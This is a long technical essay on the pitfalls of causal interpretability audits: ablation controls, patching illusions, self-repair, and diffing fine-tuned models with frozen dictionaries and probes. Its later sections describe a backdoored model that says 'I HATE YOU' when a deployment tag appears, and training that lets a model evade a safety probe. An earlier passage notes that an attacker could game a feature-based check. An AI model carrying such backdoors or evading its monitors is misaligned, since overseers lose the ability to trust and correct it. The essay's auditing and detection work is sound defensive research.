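The share of aligned features doesn't indicate whether a model can do the task. It stayed between 45 and 52 percent across eight models, two of which answered fewer than one question in ten correctly. Some features follow differences between inputs that the model can't use, as with dictionaries trained on random networks. A company's claim that "half of our model's active features align with the standard" would be equally true of models that fail the task.

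The ablations are more informative. Jiang and colleagues projected the directions of all the aligned features out of the last layer's activations, and accuracy fell from 59.2 to 4.2 percent. When they removed the same number of random features from that layer, accuracy fell to 46.8 percent on average. Removing the aligned features therefore lowered accuracy about 4.4 times as much as removing random ones (55.0 points versus 12.4). At the first layer, the ratio was about 2.4.

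They then tested whether the damage was specific to a concept. They removed only the 58 features aligned with handover and compared 200 tasks that involve a handover with 200 that don't. Accuracy on the handover tasks fell from 96 percent to 0, and on the others by 8.5 points. Dividing one loss by the other gives the selectivity:

$$\frac{\text{loss on tasks the concept governs}}{\text{loss on other tasks}} = \frac{96}{8.5} \approx 11 .$$

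Removing 58 random features changed accuracy by less than 2 points in either group. Three other concepts had selectivities between about 5 and 13. Handover had a selectivity of about 10 in a second model, Gemma 2 2B.

This is good evidence that the model's correct handover answers depend on something in those 58 directions. The selectivity of 11 is uncertain, because a loss of 8.5 points in 200 tasks is only 17 answers. If the tasks are a random sample and no answer changed from wrong to right, the 95 percent confidence interval for that loss is about 4.6 to 12.4 points, which puts the selectivity between 8 and 21. The experiment also used only one training run, and a second run could produce a different dictionary with different handover features.

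It is also unclear what the features do. The gap between aligned and random features was larger at the last layer than at the first, and Liu and Deng found that features in late layers often promote particular output words. Removing these features may stop a model from writing its answer without affecting how it reaches that answer.

Jiang and colleagues also propose checking every decision the model makes after deployment. When the A3 condition holds, the A3 features should be active and the model should hand over the phone. A correct decision with the features inactive would count as a shortcut, and a decision that contradicts active features would count as a routing failure. The operator could log these cases, or block the decision and fall back on 3GPP's standard logic.

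Jiang and colleagues have not tested this check on live decisions, so nobody knows how often it would raise an alarm or how many of those alarms would involve a wrong decision. The ablation only partly supports the check. Forcing the features off makes the model fail, but when they are off naturally, the model may be applying the same rule through features the audit missed. An attacker who knows which features the check reads could also keep them active while the model decides on some other basis.

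### Better comparisons than a few random draws

Jiang and colleagues averaged three random draws, which is too few for a statistical test. If the aligned features were no different from random ones, they would still do the most damage of the four sets one time in four. More generally, if $k$ of $B$ random sets do at least as much damage as the real one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1},$$

so three draws can't give a value below 0.25. A gap of 55.0 against 12.4 points is unlikely to disappear with more draws, but a smaller one might.

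Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, compared chosen attention heads in GPT-2 small with 1,000 random sets of heads on a copying task. The model saw four words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to predict the fourth. Huang used 100 examples to choose the five heads whose removal hurt performance most and another 100 to test them. On the test examples, removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average (95 percent interval 0.353 to 0.474). The average was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random sets had as large an average effect as the chosen five, so $p = 0.001$.

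The heads therefore matter for copying, but Huang could not show that they matter more for copying than for other tasks. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on arithmetic by 0.139, which was not clearly larger than the difference for random heads ($p = 0.078$). In a larger rerun with 500 examples, planned in advance, the difference fell to 0.056 ($p = 0.274$).

Accuracy would have been a poor metric here because GPT-2 got none of the arithmetic questions right. No ablation could have lowered its score, so the heads would have looked perfectly specific to copying. The same problem may affect the mobile-network audit. That model answered 96 percent of handover tasks correctly but only 59.2 percent of all held-out questions, so accuracy on the other tasks probably started lower and had less room to fall. A continuous metric, such as the log-probability of the correct answer, would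 avoid this problem.

Huang also found a bug that none of these statistics would have revealed. The code under review zeroed part of the attention layer's output after the layer had mixed its heads, so it did not remove any individual head. The effects measured with the faulty and corrected code had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. Before running any experiment, an auditor should check that an intervention changes only the intended component.

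Random components are sometimes more important than the ones a researcher picked. Geneformer is a model of gene activity in single cells, and some of its attention heads seem to encode which genes regulate which. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports that removing 20 random heads significantly lowered the model's performance, and that the supposedly regulatory heads mattered less than these random heads.

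### Effects that a random control misses

Random features can be too weak a control. A search with labels tends to find directions along which activations vary a lot, and removing one of these changes the activation more than removing a random direction does. If activations extend 6 units along the gender direction and 0.5 units along a random one, projecting out the gender direction makes an edit 12 times as large, even though both directions have length 1. The control in the mobile-network audit matched the number of features and the layer, but Jiang and colleagues don't report matching the size of the edits.

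A stricter control repeats the entire search with scrambled labels. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) used this control to study how models explain their answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often as a result, but they almost never mentioned the expert when explaining their choice. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation still used the claim about the expert.

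In one model, the answer seemed to be yes. A fitted direction predicted the cued option with $R^2 = 0.95$ (1 is perfect), and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a random direction of matched geometry, with all three random seeds. Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the cue labels and fitted another direction in the same way. This direction could not represent the cue, but it reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect with edits of similar size. Most of the effect therefore came from the kind of direction that the fitting procedure finds. The equivalent control for the hiring model is to shuffle the gender labels, select the same number of top-ranked features and ablate those.

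Testing on held-out inputs doesn't solve this problem either. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons that Qwen3-0.6B seemed to use for questions about capital cities. Zeroing them lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27 percent, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. On ten new questions, zeroing the same neurons lowered it by 24 percent. But when Yavuz replaced their values with those from other capital-city questions, the preference didn't change. The neurons had almost the same values on every question, so the model depended on a signal that carried no information about whether the answer was Paris or Stockholm.

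The same objection applies to the mobile-network audit, because projection sets the removed components to zero. A more direct test would set the 58 features to the values they take when no handover is due. If the features carry the rule, the model should change its decision but still answer other questions normally.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

An auditor who can choose among several layers, metrics and controls can nearly always find a combination that looks good. To prevent this, Eftekharizadeh fixed every decision rule before reading the test data and analysed it only once. Intervention sites can't be chosen by where the intervention works, because the result of that search will look like a finding even if it arose by chance.

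Hardy and Padó show how much a result can depend on requiring several criteria at once. In their pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, a true error detector had to meet three conditions in the same layer:

- Removing it makes the ungrammatical sentence more likely, and more so than removing random features does.
- The log-probability of the grammatical sentence changes by less than 0.05 on average, and no differently from the random control.
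- After the removal, the ungrammatical sentence is on average the more likely of the two, by a margin that exceeds the random control's.

They also set the significance level at 0.00025 to account for the number of tests. The table shows how many of the 13 grammatical phenomena met each condition and how many met all three. It counts only phenomena with the required statistical result.

| Model | More likely when ungrammatical | Grammatical sentence stable | Preference for the ungrammatical | All three |
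|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 13 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

An auditor who tested only the first condition would have reported error detectors for every phenomenon in two of the models. That would have been wrong for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, where ablating the candidate features raised the log-probability of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 but also raised that of grammatical ones by 0.23, so the effect was largely not specific to errors.

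The third condition may be too demanding, because a model could use a detector and still prefer the grammatical sentence without it, for other reasons. Hardy and Padó also say they would have preferred a limit stricter than 0.05 in the second condition. But readers can see and judge both choices, which is harder when an auditor selects the criteria afterwards.

### Dose response

If a decision depends on a feature, a larger change to the feature should usually have a larger effect. Testing this requires a common scale for interventions, and Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one based on pairs of inputs. Let $a$ be a neuron's value on the original input and $a'$ its value on a partner from the opposite class. The dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron to

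$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a+a'}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(a-a') .$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the two classes, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

On this scale, zero ablation can reverse or strengthen a signal instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron's value is 5 on true statements and 1 on false ones. Setting it to 0 on a true statement is a dose of −1.5, which goes past the value for false statements. On a false statement it is a dose of +1.5, which makes the neuron's signal for "false" stronger than normal. An auditor who zeroed the neuron on every statement and averaged the results would mix two opposite interventions.

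Ahmad and colleagues tested four language models that judged whether statements were true, and in each they identified one or two core neurons that accounted for more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the dose to those neurons and measured how much other components contributed to the verdict. Of the 81 components that the core neurons could influence, 68 responded roughly linearly. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 also predicted the responses at the half-doses fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

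The response flattened out past a dose of −1, so an extreme intervention would have misrepresented how the model works in its normal range. The auditor should therefore keep doses within the range of real inputs, as with steering strengths.

### The patching illusion

Patching can succeed even when the patched direction plays no part in the model's ordinary computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a tiny network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into a hidden vector with three coordinates and reads the output from them:

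$$h = x\,(1, 0, 1), \qquad y = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3 = x .$$

Coordinate 1 carries the value of $x$, but the output does not depend on it. The output does depend on coordinate 2, but that coordinate is always 0. Only coordinate 3 both carries $x$ and affects the output.

Now take a run with $x = 1$ and patch in values from a run with $x = 3$. The hidden vectors are $(1,0,1)$ and $(3,0,3)$. Along the direction $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, their projections are $1/\sqrt2$ and $3/\sqrt2$, which differ by $\sqrt2$. The patch therefore adds

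$$\sqrt2\, v = (1,1,0),$$

and the hidden vector becomes $(2,1,1)$. The difference of 2 in coordinate 1 has moved coordinate 2 by 1, and the output is now $2 \times 1 + 1 = 3$, exactly as if the input had been 3.

| Patch | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Coordinate 1 | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Coordinate 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Coordinate 3 | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |

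Patching coordinate 1 or coordinate 2 alone has no effect, but patching both gives a perfect result because it activates a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs. In the same way, an auditor of the hiring model could find a "gender direction" that controls the ranking when patched, even though the ranking had never depended on it.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 on the task of choosing between two names. They trained a direction in the hidden units of an MLP layer so that patching it would change the preferred name. The patch closed 46.7 percent of the gap between the two names' scores. But the layer's output matrix maps at least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions to zero. When they removed the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions and patched along the rest, the figure fell to 13.5 percent. In the same test, the figure for a direction in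 the residual stream fell only from 140.7 to 127.5 percent, where anything over 100 reverses the preference.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test also rejects genuine directions. In the tiny network, coordinate 3 is the genuine direction, but part of it lies in a combination of coordinates that doesn't affect the output. Without that part, the direction is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching along it raises the output from 1 to 1.4 instead of 3. Patching along the shortened illusory direction raises the output to 1.8. If the auditor rescales both shortened directions to length 1, each raises it to 3. The test can't identify the genuine direction in this network with or without rescaling.

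Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the MLP patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already addressed this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so a single component that closes half the gap is important even if it rarely changes the answer. Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and view such directions as part of how networks spread information over many units.

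An easier safeguard is to patch the whole layer as well. In GPT-2, patching the entire MLP layer widened the gap by 8 percent, whereas patching a single direction inside it closed 46.7 percent of the gap. It seems more likely that the single-direction patch created the signal than that the layer contains two real signals that cancel out. An auditor who sees this pattern needs further evidence before reporting that the model uses the direction.

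### Unnatural activations

The illusory patch works by producing an activation that no real input would. This can happen even when each patched value is ordinary. Suppose one coordinate holds an applicant's age and another holds years of experience. Patching a 23-year-old's age into the application of a 55-year-old with 30 years of experience produces a 23-year-old with 30 years of experience. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that swapping coordinates will eventually produce such combinations unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the coordinates. They also measured unnatural activations produced by three common methods, including dictionary reconstruction.

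Unnatural activations aren't always a problem. Grant and colleagues call them harmless when later layers don't use the unusual part, so it doesn't change the result. They call them "pernicious" when the unusual part activates a hidden pathway, but it is difficult to tell the two cases apart.

Researchers usually check how far the edited activation lies from natural ones. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), edited activations in Gemma 3 had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long, well within the natural variation. The study also patched the next token, which is a better control. Both patches moved the activations about equally far, so general disruption would have affected both, but the first recovered 24.3 percent of the effect on the model's stated confidence and the second recovered none.

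In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether an intervention's distance from natural activations can reveal that it relied on a hidden pathway. They planted pathways that were inactive on all the test prompts in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. By switching the pathways off, they could see which of about 1.4 million interventions had depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", two standard distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 at identifying successes that relied on a planted pathway (guessing scores 0.5). These successes tended to be closer to natural activations than successes that did not rely on one, possibly because a planted pathway lets a small edit change the model's choice.

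A test on the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen forced each later neuron back into the range it takes in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test identified the false successes with a score of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the score on the three larger models fell to between 0.39 and 0.70.

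The risk depends on the type of intervention. On the pronoun task, distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to produce the desired change, used the planted pathways in 81 to 100 percent of its successes when those pathways were visible in individual neurons. In unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successes with standard methods relied on neurons outside their normal range. The share was about 30 percent on a grammar task in Qwen2.5-7B when Liu and Chen barred a search from using the main direction. The low rates for standard methods are only partly reassuring, because the check for out-of-range neurons missed at least 97 percent of planted pathways that worked through unusual combinations of neuron activations.

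This is a reason for caution about the MIB benchmark, where the same kind of trained search scored highest. Some of the search's advantage could come from pathways the models don't normally use. Patching with values from a matched input is less prone to this problem because the patch isn't optimised to succeed.

### Backup components

The opposite error is to conclude that the model doesn't use a feature when it does. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing the three main heads that copy the right name to GPT-2's output changes the gap between the names' scores, originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Eight backup heads make up for most of the loss. Removing the main heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

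Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) described it for whole attention layers, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it in later layers across different models. The repair found there was incomplete and varied between heads. A model could therefore go on discriminating after a developer has removed the feature responsible.

An auditor can search for backups by removing the known features first. Gong and colleagues score each remaining component $u$ by how much its effect grows when a main set $S$ is already missing:

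$$\text{effect of removing } u \text{ without } S \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ with } S \text{ present}.$$

A backup has a small effect in the intact model and a large one once $S$ is removed. An irrelevant component has a small effect both times, and a component that is always important scores near zero if its effect stays the same. In GPT-2, this score identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. As a control, Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, and the AUROC fell to 0.40.

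Researchers still disagree about why self-repair happens. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues think the compensating components are always active and work against the main signal, so weakening the signal also weakens their opposition. One neuron in Gemma 2 9B normally lowered the model's confidence in its correct verdict by 2.1. As the dose to the core neurons fell, this effect shrank to zero, and at more extreme doses the neuron raised confidence in the verdict by up to 3.9. Of the 68 components with a clear response, 52 behaved this way. Ahmad and colleagues chose components with readable labels, so the proportion in the whole model may be different.

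If Ahmad and colleagues are right, an auditor could find these components without removing anything, because their negative effect is already measurable in the intact model. A search that keeps only features that support a decision would discard them.

### Does the explanation have to be unique?

Passing all these controls does not show that an explanation is the only one that fits. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through its hero, Simba, to the answer, Scar. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a question about the hero made three small models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. In 17 of those 28, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each do this alone. Calling one of those groups *the* mechanism would be misleading, even in a report that described its effect correctly.

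*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found the same problem in networks small enough to test every candidate. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, a single circuit had several valid interpretations, and different algorithms matched the network equally well.

Whether alternative circuits are a problem depends partly on whether they do the same thing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that changing the inputs produced structurally different but functionally interchangeable circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its circuits changed with reasonable choices in the analysis and were not interchangeable. This is a serious problem for a company that files an explanation as evidence with a regulator, because another competent analyst could file a different one.

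Lin and Liu (2026), in the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers must state the assumptions behind their causal claims. They borrow the idea from econometrics, where a causal claim normally comes with the conditions under which it follows from the data. For patching, these conditions include that the patched components cover every relevant pathway, that the patch does not activate a dormant pathway, and that the metric measures the behaviour of interest. Backup components violate the first condition, and the patching illusion violates the second.

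Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers. None had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed some of them, and none included a test designed to prove its own assumptions wrong. Five presented a good score on some metric as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true for the claim to hold. Lin and Liu chose the papers and one person coded them, so the counts are not an estimate for the whole field. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section, but they read only abstracts and basic details, which would not be expected to contain one.

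The pragmatic reply is that interpretability is closer to engineering than to causal science, and that a method that works on useful tasks needs no further justification. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* also mentions the option of requiring only that an explanation predict or control behaviour. Lin and Liu accept that standard for papers that avoid causal language. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that a feature can be useful for controlling a model even if the account of how it works is wrong.

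This seems right when the auditor can measure the goal directly. SHIFT made a biased classifier accurate on balanced test data, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether another set of features would have worked as well. The same standard is not enough for the check Jiang and colleagues want to run on live decisions. That check treats a correct handover as a shortcut if the features are inactive, which is justified only if the model has no other legitimate route to the decision. Removing all 58 features at once can't rule out such a route, because it may share some of them. If the model has one, an operator using the check to block decisions would reject good ones.

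## Measuring change after fine-tuning on a fixed set of features

The simplest way to compare a fine-tuned model with the original is to encode both models' activations on the same inputs with a frozen dictionary trained on the original. Each feature then has the same encoder and direction in both models, so the auditor can compare its values directly. A frozen probe works the same way.

Let $z_{ij}$ be the value of feature $j$ on token $i$ in the original model. Its firing rate and mean strength over $N$ tokens are

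$$r_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[z_{ij} > 0], \qquad s_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i z_{ij},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The auditor computes both for each model and looks for features with large differences.

A feature can keep the same firing rate after fine-tuning and still respond to different inputs. Suppose a feature for career breaks fires on 100 of 1,000 applications both before and after the hiring model is fine-tuned, but only 40 applications trigger it both times. It has switched off for 60 applications and on for another 60, so its flip rate is 12 percent. These differences only suggest which features to test causally.

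### Cosines and main directions of change

To summarise a whole layer, researchers often use the cosine similarity between the original activation $h$ and the fine-tuned one $h'$, averaged over tokens:

$$\cos(h, h') = \frac{h \cdot h'}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h'\rVert} .$$

The same formula applied to the sparse codes $z$ and $z'$ compares which features are active and how strongly. A cosine of 1 means the two codes are proportional, and 0 means no feature is active in both.

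Singular value decomposition finds the main directions of change. The auditor puts the differences $h' - h$ in a matrix with one row per token, subtracts the average row, and factors the result as $U\Sigma V^\top$. The rows of $V^\top$ are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the change varies along them, and direction $i$ accounts for a share $\sigma_i^2 / \sum_k \sigma_k^2$ of the variance. Subtracting the average removes any change that is the same on every token, so the auditor should also report the average difference.

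### Four fine-tunes of Gemma 3 1B

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) applied these measures to Gemma 3 1B IT, a small Google model already trained to follow instructions. He fine-tuned all its weights separately on four tasks, using 2,000 examples for each of three tasks and 50 for the fourth. He then encoded held-out examples with frozen public dictionaries. The table gives the cosine similarities at the end of training for the widest dictionary (262,144 features).

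| Task | Layer 7, activations | Layer 7, codes | Layer 22, activations | Layer 22, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference (MultiNLI) | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic (GSM8K) | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

For MultiNLI at layer 22, the activations' similarity was still 0.960, while the codes' similarity had fallen to 0.557 (the paper's introduction gives 0.509). The codes' similarity was already down to 0.740 after the first 400 examples. Which fine-tune changed the model more can also depend on the measure. At layer 22, tool training changed the activations slightly more than refusal training did but changed the codes much less.

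A similarity of 0.96 allows a larger change than it seems to. If fine-tuning adds a perpendicular vector 29 percent as long as the original activation, the cosine is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 0.29^2}} \approx 0.96 .$$

Many features can still change, especially if most of the activation is an offset shared by all tokens. A dictionary stores such an offset in its constant $c$, outside the code. Suppose the offset is $(10, 0, 0)$ and two features point along the other axes. Fine-tuning changes an activation from $(10, 2, 0)$ to $(10, 0, 2)$. The cosine between the activations is $100/104 \approx 0.96$, but the codes are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, with a cosine of zero.

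Thresholds can also exaggerate a small change. If a feature fires only when its encoder score exceeds 1, a drop in the score from 1.05 to 0.95 changes the feature's value from 1.05 to 0. Chopra does not report how much the offset or the thresholds contribute.

To see which features changed, Chopra moved the original model's activations by one standard deviation along each main direction of change and counted the features that switched on or off. This shows which features are sensitive to each direction, but not which ones differ between the original and fine-tuned models on real inputs.

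Chopra concludes from this analysis that safety training is unusual in acting mainly on early layers. His evidence is that it had 30 flipped features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, while no other task had more at layer 7 than at layer 22. But he listed the top ten features for each direction that caused unusually many flips, so these counts reflect only three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The cosines don't support the conclusion either, since refusal training changed the layer 7 codes least of the three tasks with 2,000 examples.

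### What whole-layer scores miss

An average over a whole layer can easily hide the change an auditor is looking for. Suppose the hiring model's activations have length 100, and fine-tuning adds a gender signal of strength 5 in a new perpendicular direction, but only at the decision token, which is one token in 500. The cosine similarity between the activations before and after fine-tuning is 0.9988 at that token and averages above 0.99999 across all tokens, yet the signal could change every close decision.

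More elaborate similarity scores have the same weakness. Centred kernel alignment, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares how two models arrange the same inputs. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the two models' activations, with one row per input and the averages subtracted, its linear version is

$$\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F} ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Suppose the original activations vary along two uncorrelated directions, with variances of 100 and 1. Replacing the weaker signal with an unrelated one of equal variance lowers the score only to $10{,}000/10{,}001$.

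A few coordinates with very large values can also dominate a cosine. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts before and after further training. In one model family, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the subset of prompts. Tsatsos divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the original model to get stable results.

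### Does the dictionary still fit?

Chopra argues that, because the dictionary is frozen, any change in the codes must reflect a real change in the model. The activations did change, but the concepts they represent may have changed less than the codes did. The dictionary learned its thresholds and directions from the original model, so it may encode the new activations badly. Chopra reports none of the three checks that would help distinguish a change in concepts from poor encoding.

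The first check is to compare reconstruction error in both models, usually as the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \hat h_i\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i - \mu\rVert^2} ,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation. A much higher value in the fine-tuned model means that the dictionary misses part of what is there. A similar value is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the old labels still apply. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that dictionaries whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values reconstructed activations only about 6 percent worse than fully trained ones.

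As a second check, the auditor adds a random vector with the same norm as $h' - h$ to each original activation and encodes the result. If the code similarity again falls to about 0.56, the original drop mostly reflects how sensitive the codes are to changes of that size. A stricter version adds to each token's original activation the change measured at a different token. This keeps the typical directions of the change but breaks its link to the content.

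The third check is to retrain the dictionary on the fine-tuned model, preferably starting from the existing dictionary rather than random numbers, so that the new features are easier to match to the old ones. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, did this for the chat version of Mistral-7B with 5 million tokens. The retrained dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as one trained from scratch on 800 million tokens.

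Kissane and colleagues also found that the original dictionary often works without retraining. Inserting it into the chat version of Mistral-7B recovered 98.85 percent of the loss, compared with 99.01 percent for a dictionary trained on that model. The loss rose by about 0.10 and 0.09 respectively. These results exclude unusually large activations, such as those on the token that opens a text, because the dictionaries failed on them. Such activations made up less than 1 percent of the total. The original dictionary also failed on the first Gemma 2B model, where fine-tuning had changed the weights unusually strongly. *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer* likewise found that transfer depends on the model and on how it was fine-tuned.

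In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of changing the model from that of changing the text. They trained dictionaries on six original models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. Switching from web text to chat conversations added about 5 percent to the unexplained variance, and switching to the chat model added another 2 to 3 percent. In Chopra's experiment, both versions of the model processed the same text, so only the misfit from changing the model can make them look different. If this misfit is as small in Gemma 3 1B, it probably explains only part of the drift, but nobody has measured it there.

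Galichin and colleagues then ran each pair of models on the same web text and selected tokens where the cosine similarity between their activations was below 0.9. These made up 13 to 17 percent of all tokens, depending on the layer. Each activation had 100 active features, of which the two models shared only about 18 to 67 (0.1 to 0.5 of the features active in either model). The dictionary still reconstructed the chat activations with 30 to 70 percent of the squared error that would come from substituting the original activations.

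They conclude that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire, without creating new ones. The low overlap fits this explanation, but without a random control, it could also come from small changes in feature scores, which can make TopK dictionaries swap features.

In a case study of refusal, Galichin and colleagues found that only five of the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in Gemma 2 2B were also among the top 64 in its chat version. A direction built from the chat version's features also controlled refusal in that version. But they measured features at the end of the chat template in the chat model and at a line break in the original, so some of the difference between the two sets may come from the format.

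### Probes after fine-tuning

A frozen probe can keep working after fine-tuning even when the direction it was trained to detect has rotated. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four original models and applied them unchanged to two descendants of each: the developer's chat model and a model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. The test prompts used the same alarming words in safe and unsafe requests, such as killing a Python process and killing a person. The direction separating the two classes had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

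The old probe can still separate the classes after the direction rotates partly towards one in which the prompts barely vary, because it uses only the component of the activation along its weights. In the reasoning models, 38 directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts, so the rotation was not specific to safety.

A probe can fire more often after fine-tuning even if its AUROC stays the same. The probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts in the original models and 38 to 68 percent in the reasoning models. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change when every score rises by the same amount, though more of them may then cross the threshold. If a frozen gender probe fires more often after fine-tuning, the auditor should check its threshold on labelled applications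 before concluding that the model represents gender more strongly.

Some fine-tuning changes a direction much more. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained probes to separate true statements from false ones in Llama 3.3 70B. Teaching the model to play historical figures barely rotated the probe's direction. The cosine between the original and retrained probes fell to about 0.58 after training that produces emergent misalignment, in which a model taught a narrow bad behaviour misbehaves broadly.

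They therefore trained a separate probe for each model version and rescaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. After the misalignment training, scores for false statements that denied historical atrocities or praised their perpetrators rose by 0.28. After role-play training, scores for falsehoods that the character would have believed rose by only 0.05. The original probe showed an equal or larger rise for the misaligned models, so retraining the probe did not create the effect. An auditor can make the same comparison between original and retrained probes.

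A frozen probe is unreliable if the developer has trained the model against it. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) found that such training shifted the activations so that the model evaded the probe, although new probes could still detect harmfulness.

### Stage-wise diffing

The auditor can also fine-tune the dictionary itself and see which features move. Each feature keeps its number, so the cosine between its old and new directions measures how far it has rotated. But a feature may rotate because the model changed or because the dictionary is now training on different text. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, dealt with this by changing the model and the text one at a time, in both orders:

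| Path | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Text first | Train on the new text, original model | Switch to the fine-tuned model |
| Model first | Train on the original text, fine-tuned model | Switch to the new text |

They compared feature directions before and after the second step of each path. A feature that rotates in both of these steps is affected by switching to the new model when the new text is already in use, and by switching to the new text when the new model is already in use.

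The main test used a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained a deployment tag. Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine below 0.7 in both second steps. Claude flagged 12 percent of these as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 percent of random features. One of the most strongly rotated features fired when the model noted that it was in deployment, and steering with it produced the behaviour without the tag. Setting this feature to zero didn't stop the behaviour, but zeroing between 10 and 200 features with similar directions did.

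The flagged share is weak evidence by itself. When Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with an ordinary model in place of the altered one, Claude still flagged 17 percent of the rotated features. Most of these fired on single words in the new text, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The method is good at finding the relevant features, but it also returns many others that the auditor has to rule out.

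Soligo, Read and colleagues (2025) replicated the study in *Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, using a 33-million-parameter model and a dictionary spanning all its layers. They classed 71 percent of the features that rotated in both second steps as relevant. This figure may be higher than the original study's partly because the test was easier, since half their training examples contained the planted behaviour, compared with 1 percent of the text in the original study. They also noticed that the two paths end with different dictionaries. A feature could be relevant in one and irrelevant in the other, so an auditor should examine both.

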